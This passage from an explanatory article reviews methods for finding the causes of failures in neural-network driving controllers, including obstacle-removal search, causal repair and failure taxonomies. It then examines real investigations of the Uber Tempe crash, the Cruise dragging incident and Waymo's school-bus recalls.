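Sometimes an investigator needs exactly that. Suppose D stands slightly to one side, so the lidar does detect it, but only after the car has begun to swerve round A. D had no effect on the crash, but it would have made the car swerve if A had been absent, so removing A alone doesn't prevent the crash into B. Removing A and D together does, so each has responsibility 1/2. Both obstacles were observed, and the car hits B either way, so none of the changes that Elimelech and colleagues made can distinguish A from D.

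A causal model with more layers could distinguish A from D. The investigator could add one variable for "began to turn because of A" and another for "began to turn later because of D". The second variable was 0 in the actual run. If the investigator holds it at 0 and removes A, the crash doesn't happen, so A is a cause and D is not. The investigator could also avoid naming A and D in the variables by recording only whether the car began to turn at second 10 or at second 12. Halpern and Pearl show that time-stamped variables like these give the right answer when two people throw stones at a bottle and one stone hits it first, even if no variable records whose stone hit.

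In principle, these definitions can handle a closed loop, where a steering command affects the car's position and the position affects the next command. The definitions assume that causes don't run in circles, and giving each moment its own variables satisfies that assumption, because the command at second 10 affects only later positions. But the resulting model is large. A 40-second run of the track car, at one command per second, needs 40 copies of the observation, the command and the state, whereas the two-layer model needs one variable per obstacle. Elimelech and colleagues chose two layers to keep the computation manageable and plan to work on deeper models.

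### What does it mean to remove something?

Removing an obstacle from a simulated track leaves another ordinary track. This is an advantage over image classification, where blacking out pixels produces pictures no camera would take.

On a real road, it is less clear what removing an object involves. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who is walking round a parked van, and an investigator deletes the van from a reconstruction. In the two-layer model, the pedestrian still walks in a curve round the empty space, because the model treats the elements as independent of each other. The alternative is to add an equation for how the van affects the pedestrian's path, which requires a theory of what the pedestrian would have done without it. If deleting the van prevents the crash, the reason could be that the car has a clearer view or that the pedestrian is no longer in the road, and those are different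 findings.

Deleting an obstacle is also the largest change an investigator can make to it. Two obstacles can both have responsibility 1 even if one mattered only because it stood 10 centimetres too far to the left and the other would have caused a failure almost anywhere. Yaacov and colleagues therefore let obstacles move as well as disappear, and give an obstacle a higher score when a small shift is enough to prevent the failure, as *How do algorithms find the cause of a failure, and how well do they work?* describes.

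### Several explanations for one crash

A crash can have more than one sufficient explanation, as in the example. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) describes the same property in image classifiers. Elimelech and colleagues look for the smallest explanation, which is easy to read, but a set of two obstacles is no more likely than a set of three to have caused the crash in the original run.

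When a failure has several causes, how to use them depends on the purpose. To prevent future accidents, Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues suggest in *Actual Causality Canvas* collecting all the sufficient causes, whether or not each was active in this accident. For the car that detected D late, the list includes "D and B", because the same layout without A would also cause a crash. To assign liability, they focus on the causes that include people and compare their degrees of responsibility.

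An obstacle that appears in every sufficient explanation has responsibility 1, because if the same outcome still occurred without it, some of the remaining obstacles would form a sufficient explanation that left it out. But an obstacle with responsibility 1 can be missing from a sufficient explanation. In one simulated crash from Yaacov and colleagues, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the outcome, but the only sufficient explanation contains three of them.

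This can happen without contradiction if one of the two extra obstacles shifts the car's path to the left and the other shifts it back to the right. When both are present, the shifts cancel and the car crashes, just as it does when neither is there. If only one is present, the car passes safely to one side. Each extra obstacle is therefore a but-for cause of the crash when both are present, even though removing both would not prevent it.

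An investigator who reports only the sufficient explanation would leave out two places where a small change would have saved the car. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that necessary sets may be better for explaining failures, and plan to study these sets.

### Does "A and B" explain the crash?

It is arguably an explanation because it supports claims that an investigator can test, such as that the car would not have hit B without A and that C made no difference. Nobody could see this just by looking at a scene with 15 obstacles. It also gives engineers a much simpler scene in which to reproduce the failure and test a repair.

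The second part of Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* defines an explanation relative to what someone already knows. Roughly, an explanation is a fact that the person was unsure of and that, if true, would be an actual cause. "There were obstacles at A and B" could explain the crash to someone who knew only that the car had crashed. An investigator with a full recording already knows where the obstacles were and learns only which of them mattered.

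The objection to calling obstacles A and B the cause is that the specification requires the car to avoid obstacles, and it avoids most of them. Citing A and B doesn't explain why the car swerved around A without leaving room for B. The sensor may have detected B too late, or the network may have misjudged the gap. The causal model can't distinguish these explanations because the network is part of its equations, not one of its variables. For the same reason, the controller could never count as a cause in this model, even if every other controller would have driven through safely.

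Reproducing the outcome also doesn't guarantee that the car fails for the same reason. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a small patch of an image was enough for the network to give its original answer, but with a confidence of only 0.04. Similarly, a car alone with A and B might hit B at a different speed and angle, after a different series of commands.

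Elimelech and colleagues make modest claims for sufficient explanations, describing them as useful for "localizing concerns" and for generating new examples of failure. That modesty seems right for an engineer repairing the controller, who can learn from "A and B" where to look but not what to change. But "A and B" is a complete answer for someone who wants to know why the car crashed today on a track it completed yesterday, before anyone had put A there.

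Engineers can learn more by moving A and B and recording which positions prevent the crash. If the car hits B only when A hides it until the last two seconds, late detection is the likely cause. If the car also hits B when B is in plain view throughout, the engineers have to look for another cause.

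## How do algorithms find the cause of a failure, and how well do they work?

When a car crashes in a simulator, a program can remove some of the obstacles, run the scene again and check whether the same crash happens. With a few hundred such runs, it can usually find a small set that reproduces the crash, at least in scenes with up to 15 obstacles. Other methods look for the cause in the controller's decisions, in the signals inside a simulation model, or in recordings of many failures. Several of these methods have found causes in small test problems, but there is much less evidence that engineers can use the results to build safer systems.

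### Trying every combination of obstacles

Elimelech and colleagues describe two algorithms that look for a sufficient explanation, meaning a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash. The simpler one runs the simulation once for each subset of the obstacles that the car observed, with the rest removed, and returns the smallest subset with which the car still hits the same obstacle.

This exhaustive search always finds a smallest explanation, but each additional observed obstacle doubles the number of runs. It takes 8 runs for 3 obstacles, 1,024 for 10, and more than a million for 20.

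### Guided search

The other algorithm estimates each obstacle's responsibility for the crash and tries the highest-scoring obstacles first:

1. Remove a random selection of the observed obstacles and run the scene. Do this a fixed number of times, such as 200.
2. Whenever the outcome changes, record which obstacles were missing. Then discard any recorded set that contains a smaller recorded set.
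3. Score each obstacle as 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that contains it, or 0 if no set does.
4. Start with an empty track and add the obstacles in order of their scores until the original crash returns.
5. Try every subset of the obstacles now on the track, and keep the smallest one that still reproduces the crash. This step, called minimisation, is optional.

In the earlier example, a car swerves round obstacle A and hits B, with C standing beyond B. If one random run removes A and C together, the car no longer hits B. The algorithm records the pair, so C gets a score of 1/2 although it made no difference. If another run removes A alone, the algorithm discards the pair, and C loses that score. With enough runs, A and B score 1 and C scores 0. Step 4 then tries A alone, which causes no crash, and A with B, which causes one. Step 5 has only four subsets to check.

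A poor ranking means more checking in step 5. If C came first, the track would hold all three obstacles before the crash happened again, and step 5 would have eight subsets to check. Each unnecessary obstacle added in step 4 doubles the number of subsets.

Guided search with minimisation may also miss the smallest explanation in the whole scene, because a smaller one might include an obstacle that step 4 never added.

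### How many runs does an explanation take?

Elimelech and colleagues tested both algorithms on 32 crashes in LiteRacer, the simulator with the obstructed track. The scenes had 6, 9, 12 or 15 obstacles, with eight crashes for each number of obstacles. The table gives the medians from tests that used 200 random runs to estimate responsibility.

| Obstacles in the scene | Explanation size: exhaustive | Explanation size: guided | Explanation size: guided, minimised | Runs: exhaustive | Runs: guided | Runs: guided, minimised |
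|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 64 | 205 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 192 | 206 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1,024 | 207 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 7.5 | 3 | 1,152 | 207 | 399 |

Two or three obstacles were typically enough to reproduce a crash, even in the largest scenes. Guided search returned more than twice as many obstacles as necessary without minimisation, but matched exhaustive search in every case when minimisation was added.

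With 200 random runs, guided search with minimisation took fewer runs than exhaustive search only in the larger scenes, although Elimelech and colleagues write more generally that it still took less effort. In their figures, it needed about a third as many runs as exhaustive search with 12 and 15 obstacles. It needed more runs in the smaller scenes, 237 instead of 64 with 6 obstacles and 342 instead of 192 with 9. A scene with 6 obstacles has only 64 subsets, so 200 random runs repeat many of them and take longer than trying each one once.

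The number of random runs also matters. With 100 random runs instead of 200, the ranking for scenes with 15 obstacles was worse, so step 4 typically put nine or ten obstacles on the track instead of seven or eight. The total rose to 1,261 runs, more than exhaustive search needed. With 300 random runs, the total was 435. An engineer has to choose the number of random runs before knowing how difficult the crash will be to explain.

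Exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 runs, far fewer than the 32,768 needed for 15 observed obstacles, because a car that crashes early never observes the obstacles further along. Since 1,152 is halfway between 2⁸ and 2¹¹, the two middle crashes must have involved 8 and 11 observed obstacles.

A small change would make exhaustive search much faster. The tested version keeps going after it has found a subset that works. If it tried the subsets in order of size, it could stop at the first success and still be certain that no smaller explanation existed. For a crash with 11 observed obstacles and an explanation of three, this would take at most

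$$1 + 11 + 55 + 165 = 232 \text{ runs,}$$

compared with the median of 399 for guided search. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that scenes of this size need guided search. Larger problems probably do. With 30 observed obstacles and an explanation of five, searching in order of size could take 174,437 runs.

### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Responsibility scores are a coarse guide to which obstacles to try first, because many obstacles can have the same score. In the crash with five but-for causes described earlier, all five score 1, so the scores don't help the search find the three that form the sufficient explanation.

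Yaacov and colleagues (October 2026) break such ties by moving obstacles as well as removing them. Their score depends on the distance *d* between the original layout and the closest layout that changes the outcome by moving a minimal set of obstacles that includes this one:

$$\text{distance-weighted responsibility} = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

The score is 1/1.25, or 0.8, if a shift of 0.25 is enough, and 0.2 if it takes a shift of 4. The researchers estimated the scores for the five obstacles from 200 random changes to the layout. The fourth column below follows from the formula.

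| Obstacle | Old score | New score | Distance *d* | In the sufficient explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.52 | yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.63 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.78 | no |

The three obstacles in the explanation now come first, so the search reproduces the crash after adding only those three. Breaking the old ties at random would put them first only one time in ten.

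An engineer might also find the new scores useful in themselves. For example, moving obstacle 8 slightly would have prevented the collision, while obstacle 0 would have had to move about 16 times as far.

To estimate the scores, the algorithm repeatedly moves a random selection of obstacles by random amounts, then checks the resulting layouts in order from the smallest change to the largest. When a layout changes the outcome, each moved obstacle gets the score for that distance, unless some of the moved obstacles already form a recorded cause. An obstacle's estimated score is too low if no random layout includes the small shift that would have saved the car, and too high if the obstacle had no effect but moved at the same time as one that mattered.

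Users also have to define distance. Yaacov and colleagues tried two definitions. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance compares each obstacle's old and new positions. Chamfer distance measures how far each point in one layout is from the nearest point in the other, so it is zero when two identical obstacles swap places, even though the Euclidean distance may be large. The advantage over the old score was similar with both definitions.

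The old score is described as a special case of the new one, in which distance means the number of obstacles changed. The formula doesn't exactly reproduce the old score, because a single obstacle would then score 1/2 instead of 1. The obstacles would still be ranked in the same order, so the search would not change.

### Results in two simulators

Yaacov and colleagues tested the method on 12 types of track in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator with its own neural controller. They collected 100 crashes on each type, in scenes with 10 to 14 obstacles, and used only crashes in which the car had observed every obstacle. On average, the new ranking needed fewer simulation runs than the old one to find an explanation, often far fewer. Calculating the distances added almost no computing time.

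A crash may have several explanations, so the researchers also tested how well each ranking covers all of them. They added obstacles in ranked order and recorded what share of the explanations was complete at each point. The scores in the next table are that share averaged over the whole ranking, then averaged across the published results for each simulator.

| | Old ranking | Distance-weighted ranking |
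|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, 12 types of track | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| MetaDrive, 3 types of track | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The new ranking was better in 74 of the 75 combinations of track type and number of obstacles, and practically tied in the other. This is strong evidence that it is better than the old ranking, but weaker evidence that either is good. A random order would score about 0.25 if every explanation contained three obstacles, and about 0.17 if every one contained five, so the old ranking may have been no better than chance in LiteRacer. For a crash with 12 obstacles and a single explanation containing three of them, a perfect ranking would score about 0.8.

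A bad ranking wastes runs but doesn't produce a wrong explanation. In the worst case, the search puts every obstacle back on the track, which reproduces the original crash, and then removes the ones that aren't needed to cause it.

### Which decisions would have to change?

All these algorithms change the scene and leave the controller as it is, but an engineer repairing the controller needs to know which of its decisions to change.

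*Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) treats those decisions as the possible causes. Its test problem is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car starts in a valley and has to reach a point on the hill to its right within 110 steps. The car must first back up the hill on the left to gain momentum. A small neural network uses the car's position and speed to set the direction and force of the push. In the paper's example, the car doesn't reach the point in time.

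The method divides the possible positions and speeds into 252 cells and the possible pushes into 20 levels. The network becomes a table with 252 entries, one push for each cell. The method fills in new tables at random until one gets the car up the hill in time. It then moves each entry back towards its original value, keeping each change only if the car still succeeds. The entries that still differ from the original table are the cause, and their new values are the repair.

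In the reported case, 153 of the 252 entries had changed. The repaired controller reached the goal, but replacing most of a controller's behaviour doesn't do much to diagnose the failure. Some of the changes also seem unnecessary. A run of 110 steps can use at most about 110 entries, so about 40 of the 153 changes can't have affected the repaired run. Perhaps those changes were necessary when the program tested them, but not after it had restored later entries.

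Moving the entries back towards their original values took two and a half hours on one processor core, or 83 minutes with a faster search, almost all of it spent on simulation. The repair applies to only one starting position and speed, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the car may still fail from others. The method would also be very hard to extend to a controller that receives images. Even if each of the track car's 5,000 lidar pixels could take only two values, the table would need 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries.

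A search that finds no successful table doesn't prove that the controller didn't cause the failure, either. There are about 10³²⁸ possible tables, so a huge number could work even if fewer than one in a million do.

### Comparing thousands of recorded runs

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, look for the earliest bad decision in a failed run by comparing it with other runs. A decision counts as the cause if it meets three conditions:

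- The decision and the failure both occurred in the run under investigation.
- In some other run, the controller made a different decision in the same circumstances, and there was no failure.
- In every sufficiently similar run with the original decision, the failure followed.

In one example, two simulated lunar landers had drifted to the same position, left of the landing pad. One fired its left engine, moved right and landed on the pad, while the other fired its main engine and missed. The method identifies the decision to fire the main engine as the cause of the miss.

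Checking the three conditions against many runs is slow. The researchers first used an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together. Their method now looks for the first two conditions in a small sample of runs and enlarges the sample only if necessary. For the third, it merges similar states so there are fewer cases to check. On the lunar lander, this method handled 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds, while the solver alone exceeded its 20-minute limit at 20,000. The fastest version replaced the solver with ordinary tools for searching data.

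The lander data came from more than 570 different neural networks, because a single network would always make the same decision in the same circumstances. This weakens the comparison between runs, since different networks may have controlled the two landers and could also have made different decisions later. The third condition provides some protection, but only if the collection contains enough similar runs.

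The same problem is easier to see in a simulated F-16 fighter, which has to climb from 1,450 to 1,800 feet. In the failed run, the autopilot opens the throttle to 64% at the first step, then raises the nose steeply and pushes it down again so hard that the aircraft exceeds a safety limit. In the successful run, the autopilot starts with the throttle closed and climbs more gently. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour regard the first decision as the cause. But the elevator command at the second step is also about twice as strong in the failed run. The two runs don't show whether the aircraft would have climbed safely if the autopilot had opened the throttle and then raised the nose gently. An engineer could find out by rerunning the failed flight with only one command changed, as the methods for obstacles do.

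### Tracing a fault through a model

Engineers often build a system in Simulink, a program in which they connect blocks that represent components such as sensors and motors. They can record the signals between the blocks. *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models* (Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues, 2019) presents CPSDebug, a tool that uses those recordings.

The tool learns how the signals normally behave and looks for the first departures from that behavior. In one example, the researchers ran 150 tests on a model of an aircraft's elevator controls that had 361 internal signals. The tool inferred 96 rules from the 149 tests that passed, such as that a certain mode is always 2 or 3. In the remaining test, the researchers made one position sensor fail after 2 seconds and another after 4. That test broke 17 rules involving only five blocks, and the violations began at about 2 and 4 seconds.

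An engineer who saw only the pilot's commands and the elevator's movement would have noticed nothing until the fourth second, when the elevator stopped following the commands. The tool traced the problem back to the earlier sensor failure, which the backup systems had hidden. An explanation that consists only of obstacles leaves out this kind of history.

The tool works because the signals in a Simulink model have meanings. If one of the blocks is a neural network, the tool can show that the network's output became unusual, but the signals inside the network are as hard to interpret as its weights. An unusual signal also isn't necessarily faulty. If the passing tests never included a sharp turn, even a correct response to one could break the rules.

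### Changing the test until it passes

Another way to explain a failed test is to find a small change that would have made it pass. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a tool that does this for the inputs of Simulink models. DeCaF trains a machine-learning model on passed and failed tests, uses it to propose changes to a failed test, and runs the simulation to check them. It then summarises the successful changes as a rule.

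One example is an automatic gearbox, where the engine speed must not exceed 4,750 revolutions per minute. In the failed test, the engine exceeds that speed within 10 seconds. The tool finds a version of the test that passes, and the resulting rule has three parts: less throttle during the first 7 seconds, more braking between about 17 and 33 seconds, and less throttle again after about 36 seconds. If the requirement covers only the first 10 seconds, the last two parts come too late to have helped. An engineer therefore has to check which parts of such a rule matter.

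Ghazal and colleagues tried six versions of the tool on 402 failed tests of a gearbox, a cruise control and a line of five cars. The best version, which searched the existing tests for similar ones that should pass, found a working change for 82% of failures, averaged over the three systems. The two versions that changed inputs at random found one for 46% and 55%. The researchers also checked whether the changes were necessary by undoing parts of each one to see whether the failure came back, and the random versions did best on this check. A tool that repairs more tests may therefore also make more unnecessary changes.

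A rule about inputs may also describe something the engineer can't control. One rule for the cruise control is that the car in front must not brake harder than 0.5 during the first five seconds. This shows which outside conditions the controller depends on, but it doesn't help an engineer improve the controller. Ghazal and colleagues suggest using the tool first, to separate real defects from tests that go beyond what the system was designed to handle.

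### Sorting failures into categories

A company with thousands of failures may care more about which kinds are common than about the cause of each one. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses vision-language models to sort failures by kind. One model takes images from before and after each failure and writes a probable reason. Another groups the reasons into named categories, such as "rear-end collisions".

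The written reasons agreed with an expert's in 76% of 100 simulated failures of a kitchen robot and 57% of failures on real robots, according to a language model that compared them. Gupta and colleagues also sorted 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses, but people were driving those cars, so the result doesn't show how well the method would sort failures of self-driving cars. They acknowledge that the models can produce plausible but wrong explanations. The method doesn't rerun a failure without its supposed cause to test the explanation.

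Their study is the only one of these to test whether such explanations help developers train a better controller. A simulated robot that navigates by camera often collided with things in an office building. The categories of failure included featureless walls, thin protruding objects and narrow gaps. When the researchers collected 40,000 more training samples in places with those features, the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. It fell only to 34% when they collected the same number evenly across the building.

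The difference is large, but it comes from one robot. The result also doesn't show that the categories were necessary. Collecting more samples wherever the robot had crashed, without identifying the causes, might have worked as well, and the researchers didn't report that comparison.

Another test compared a vision-language model's warnings of upcoming failures with and without the list of categories. On dashcam videos, the list raised the model's accuracy score from 54 to 71 out of 100, and the average warning came 0.61 seconds ahead instead of 0.47. The categories clearly helped in this test, because the rest of the system was the same.

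### What the methods need, and their shared limits

The methods differ in what they need as much as in what they return:

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle search (Elimelech and colleagues, Yaacov and colleagues) | a repeatable simulator, obstacles that can be removed or moved, a choice of failure types | a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash |
| Causal repair (Lu and colleagues) | a repeatable simulator, a table of the controller's outputs | the decisions to change and their new values |
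| Comparison of runs (Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour) | many recorded runs, both failed and successful | the earliest bad decision |
| CPSDebug (Bartocci and colleagues) | a model with readable internal signals, passing tests | where and when signals first became abnormal |
| DeCaF (Ghazal and colleagues) | a model that can be run, a formal requirement | a changed input that passes, and a rule |
| Failure categories (Gupta and colleagues) | recordings of failures, large vision-language models | named groups of failures |

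Most of the methods depend on simulation, so their explanations are only as accurate as the simulator. The obstacle searches also need each scene to give the same result every time it is run. If one run in 20 ended with the wrong outcome, a search of 399 runs would contain about 20 errors, and a single error can change the explanation. Repeating each run ten times would reduce the errors but raise the total to almost 4,000 runs.

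The scenes are also small and simple. Their obstacles are fixed circles that don't react to one another as road users do. A busy junction may contain 30 or more relevant road users, signs and parked vehicles. Thirty elements have about a billion subsets, so trying them all at one second per run would take about 34 years. Guided search would need far fewer runs if its ranking remained good, but the published tests use at most 15 obstacles.

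There is little evidence on whether the output of these algorithms is useful. Elimelech, Yaacov and their colleagues measured the size of the explanations and how many runs they took, but not whether anyone could use them. Bartocci and colleagues report that engineers from industry found their tool's output potentially valuable, which is encouraging, but this is an opinion rather than a measured improvement. Lu and colleagues repaired a controller, but only for one starting state.

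Researchers could test the obstacle explanations much as Gupta and colleagues tested their categories. They could retrain one copy of the track car on variations of the two or three obstacles in each explanation and another on variations of the complete scenes, then compare how often each copy crashes on new layouts. If both crashed equally often, the explanations would not have improved the repair, although they might still matter to someone who has to account for the crash.

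## What have investigations of self-driving crashes been able to explain?

Investigators can't rerun a real crash with an obstacle removed, so they work from what the car recorded, what its developers tell them about the design, and sometimes a simulation. In the best-documented cases, they could establish what the car detected, where its software predicted people would go, and which rule then made it brake or keep driving, but not why the software produced a wrong label or prediction. Several investigations also found that design decisions, inattentive people or the company's conduct mattered at least as much as the software's mistake.

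### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

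| Seconds before impact | Label the software gave the woman | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
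| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its recorded positions. It predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software never used her whole path to predict where she would go next.

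A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the crash would still have left the car enough room to stop. Judging from the logged speeds, it was then about 48 metres from the point of impact. It needed about 42 metres to stop, given that the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second.

The software did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, when about 22 metres remained. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency. Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that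 would only soften the impact.

The car itself could have braked harder. Police determined that it could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to respond, so the car might still have hit the woman, but at well below the actual 39 mph.

The operator was the main safeguard. A cabin camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video on a mobile device, and Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one less than five months earlier.

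Whenever Uber's system was driving, it also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. Both companies thought the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walk in a straight line, so the real system might have done worse.

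By the but-for test, the crash therefore had several causes. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It didn't list the wrong labels as a cause or a contributing factor. The NTSB reasoned that developers should expect a system under test to fail, so the danger depends on their safeguards for catching its failures.

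Uber changed the software to keep an object's recorded positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even if that can only make a collision less severe. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Fortune reports Uber's estimate that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

The log doesn't show why the labels kept changing. The NTSB attributes the software's failure to label the woman a pedestrian to a design that did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. That explains the missing path better than the label "vehicle". Uber could fix the car without knowing why the labels changed, because a wrong label does less harm if the software keeps a record of where the object has been.

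### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved again, dragging her 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the media. Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman and the other car before they collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The car then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, so the software pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

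Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that led the car to drag the woman. The software failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

All three are errors of perception, but pulling over was a design decision, presumably meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. If the design had required the car to stay still until someone checked underneath it, the same errors would not have led to the dragging.

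Investigators also examined the company's conduct. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said this was partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports Quinn Emanuel's finding that Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a video of the crash to regulators but didn't mention the dragging aloud, even though connection problems kept some officials from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel also found that the evidence did not establish that anyone intended to mislead the regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its employees.

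Outsiders can check only part of this account. Koopman (2024), who reconstructed the crash from the published reports, notes that the 86-page technical analysis is redacted. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise's permits were suspended, so it had no driverless cars on California's roads to show whether a repair worked.

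### Two Waymo cars and the same pickup truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the towed pickup would move. The pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following directly behind it. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024.

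As the second collision illustrates, two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas if one person misjudges an odd-looking load, the next driver will probably judge it correctly. Failures within a fleet are therefore not independent, although the formula for failure-free miles assumes they are.

Waymo described the situation in which the prediction fails, but not why it fails. The software may have expected the pickup to travel in the direction it was facing, or its training data may have contained too few vehicles towed backwards. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in the recall form's field for the cause. It did the same in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, about collisions with chains and gates.

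### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this happened.

In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how its software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software already had a feature that made a car move if the car was blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off. Waymo reports that this did not happen before the update.

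This is a real example of an update breaking something else. The new prediction method could have been more accurate overall and still caused the problem, because an old rule used its output in a way the developers hadn't anticipated.

Waymo's first known incident of this kind happened on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars. The fix gave staying still for a school bus priority over getting out of the way. Like Uber, Waymo could correct the rule without explaining why the predictions were wrong.

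*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 of the violations by late January 2026, including some after the recall. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four since the November update.

At least one of the later violations happened differently. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles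 also passed the bus.

This was another illegal pass, like those in the autumn, but this time the car waited until a person gave it the wrong answer. An investigator who counted all illegal passes as one type of failure would conclude that the November fix hadn't worked, but one who sorted them by mechanism might conclude that it had, and that a different fault produced the same result. The preliminary report doesn't explain why the software needed to ask or why the assistant answered "No".

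Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further violation in Austin on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the incidents had happened after the remedy was complete and that it would look for their causes.

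The article doesn't give the number of later incidents or the number of school buses the cars met, so we can't calculate whether the rate rose or fell. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for part of that period and police don't issue a citation for every violation.

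### Would a slower car have missed the child?

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to Waymo, quoted by Blad, the software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

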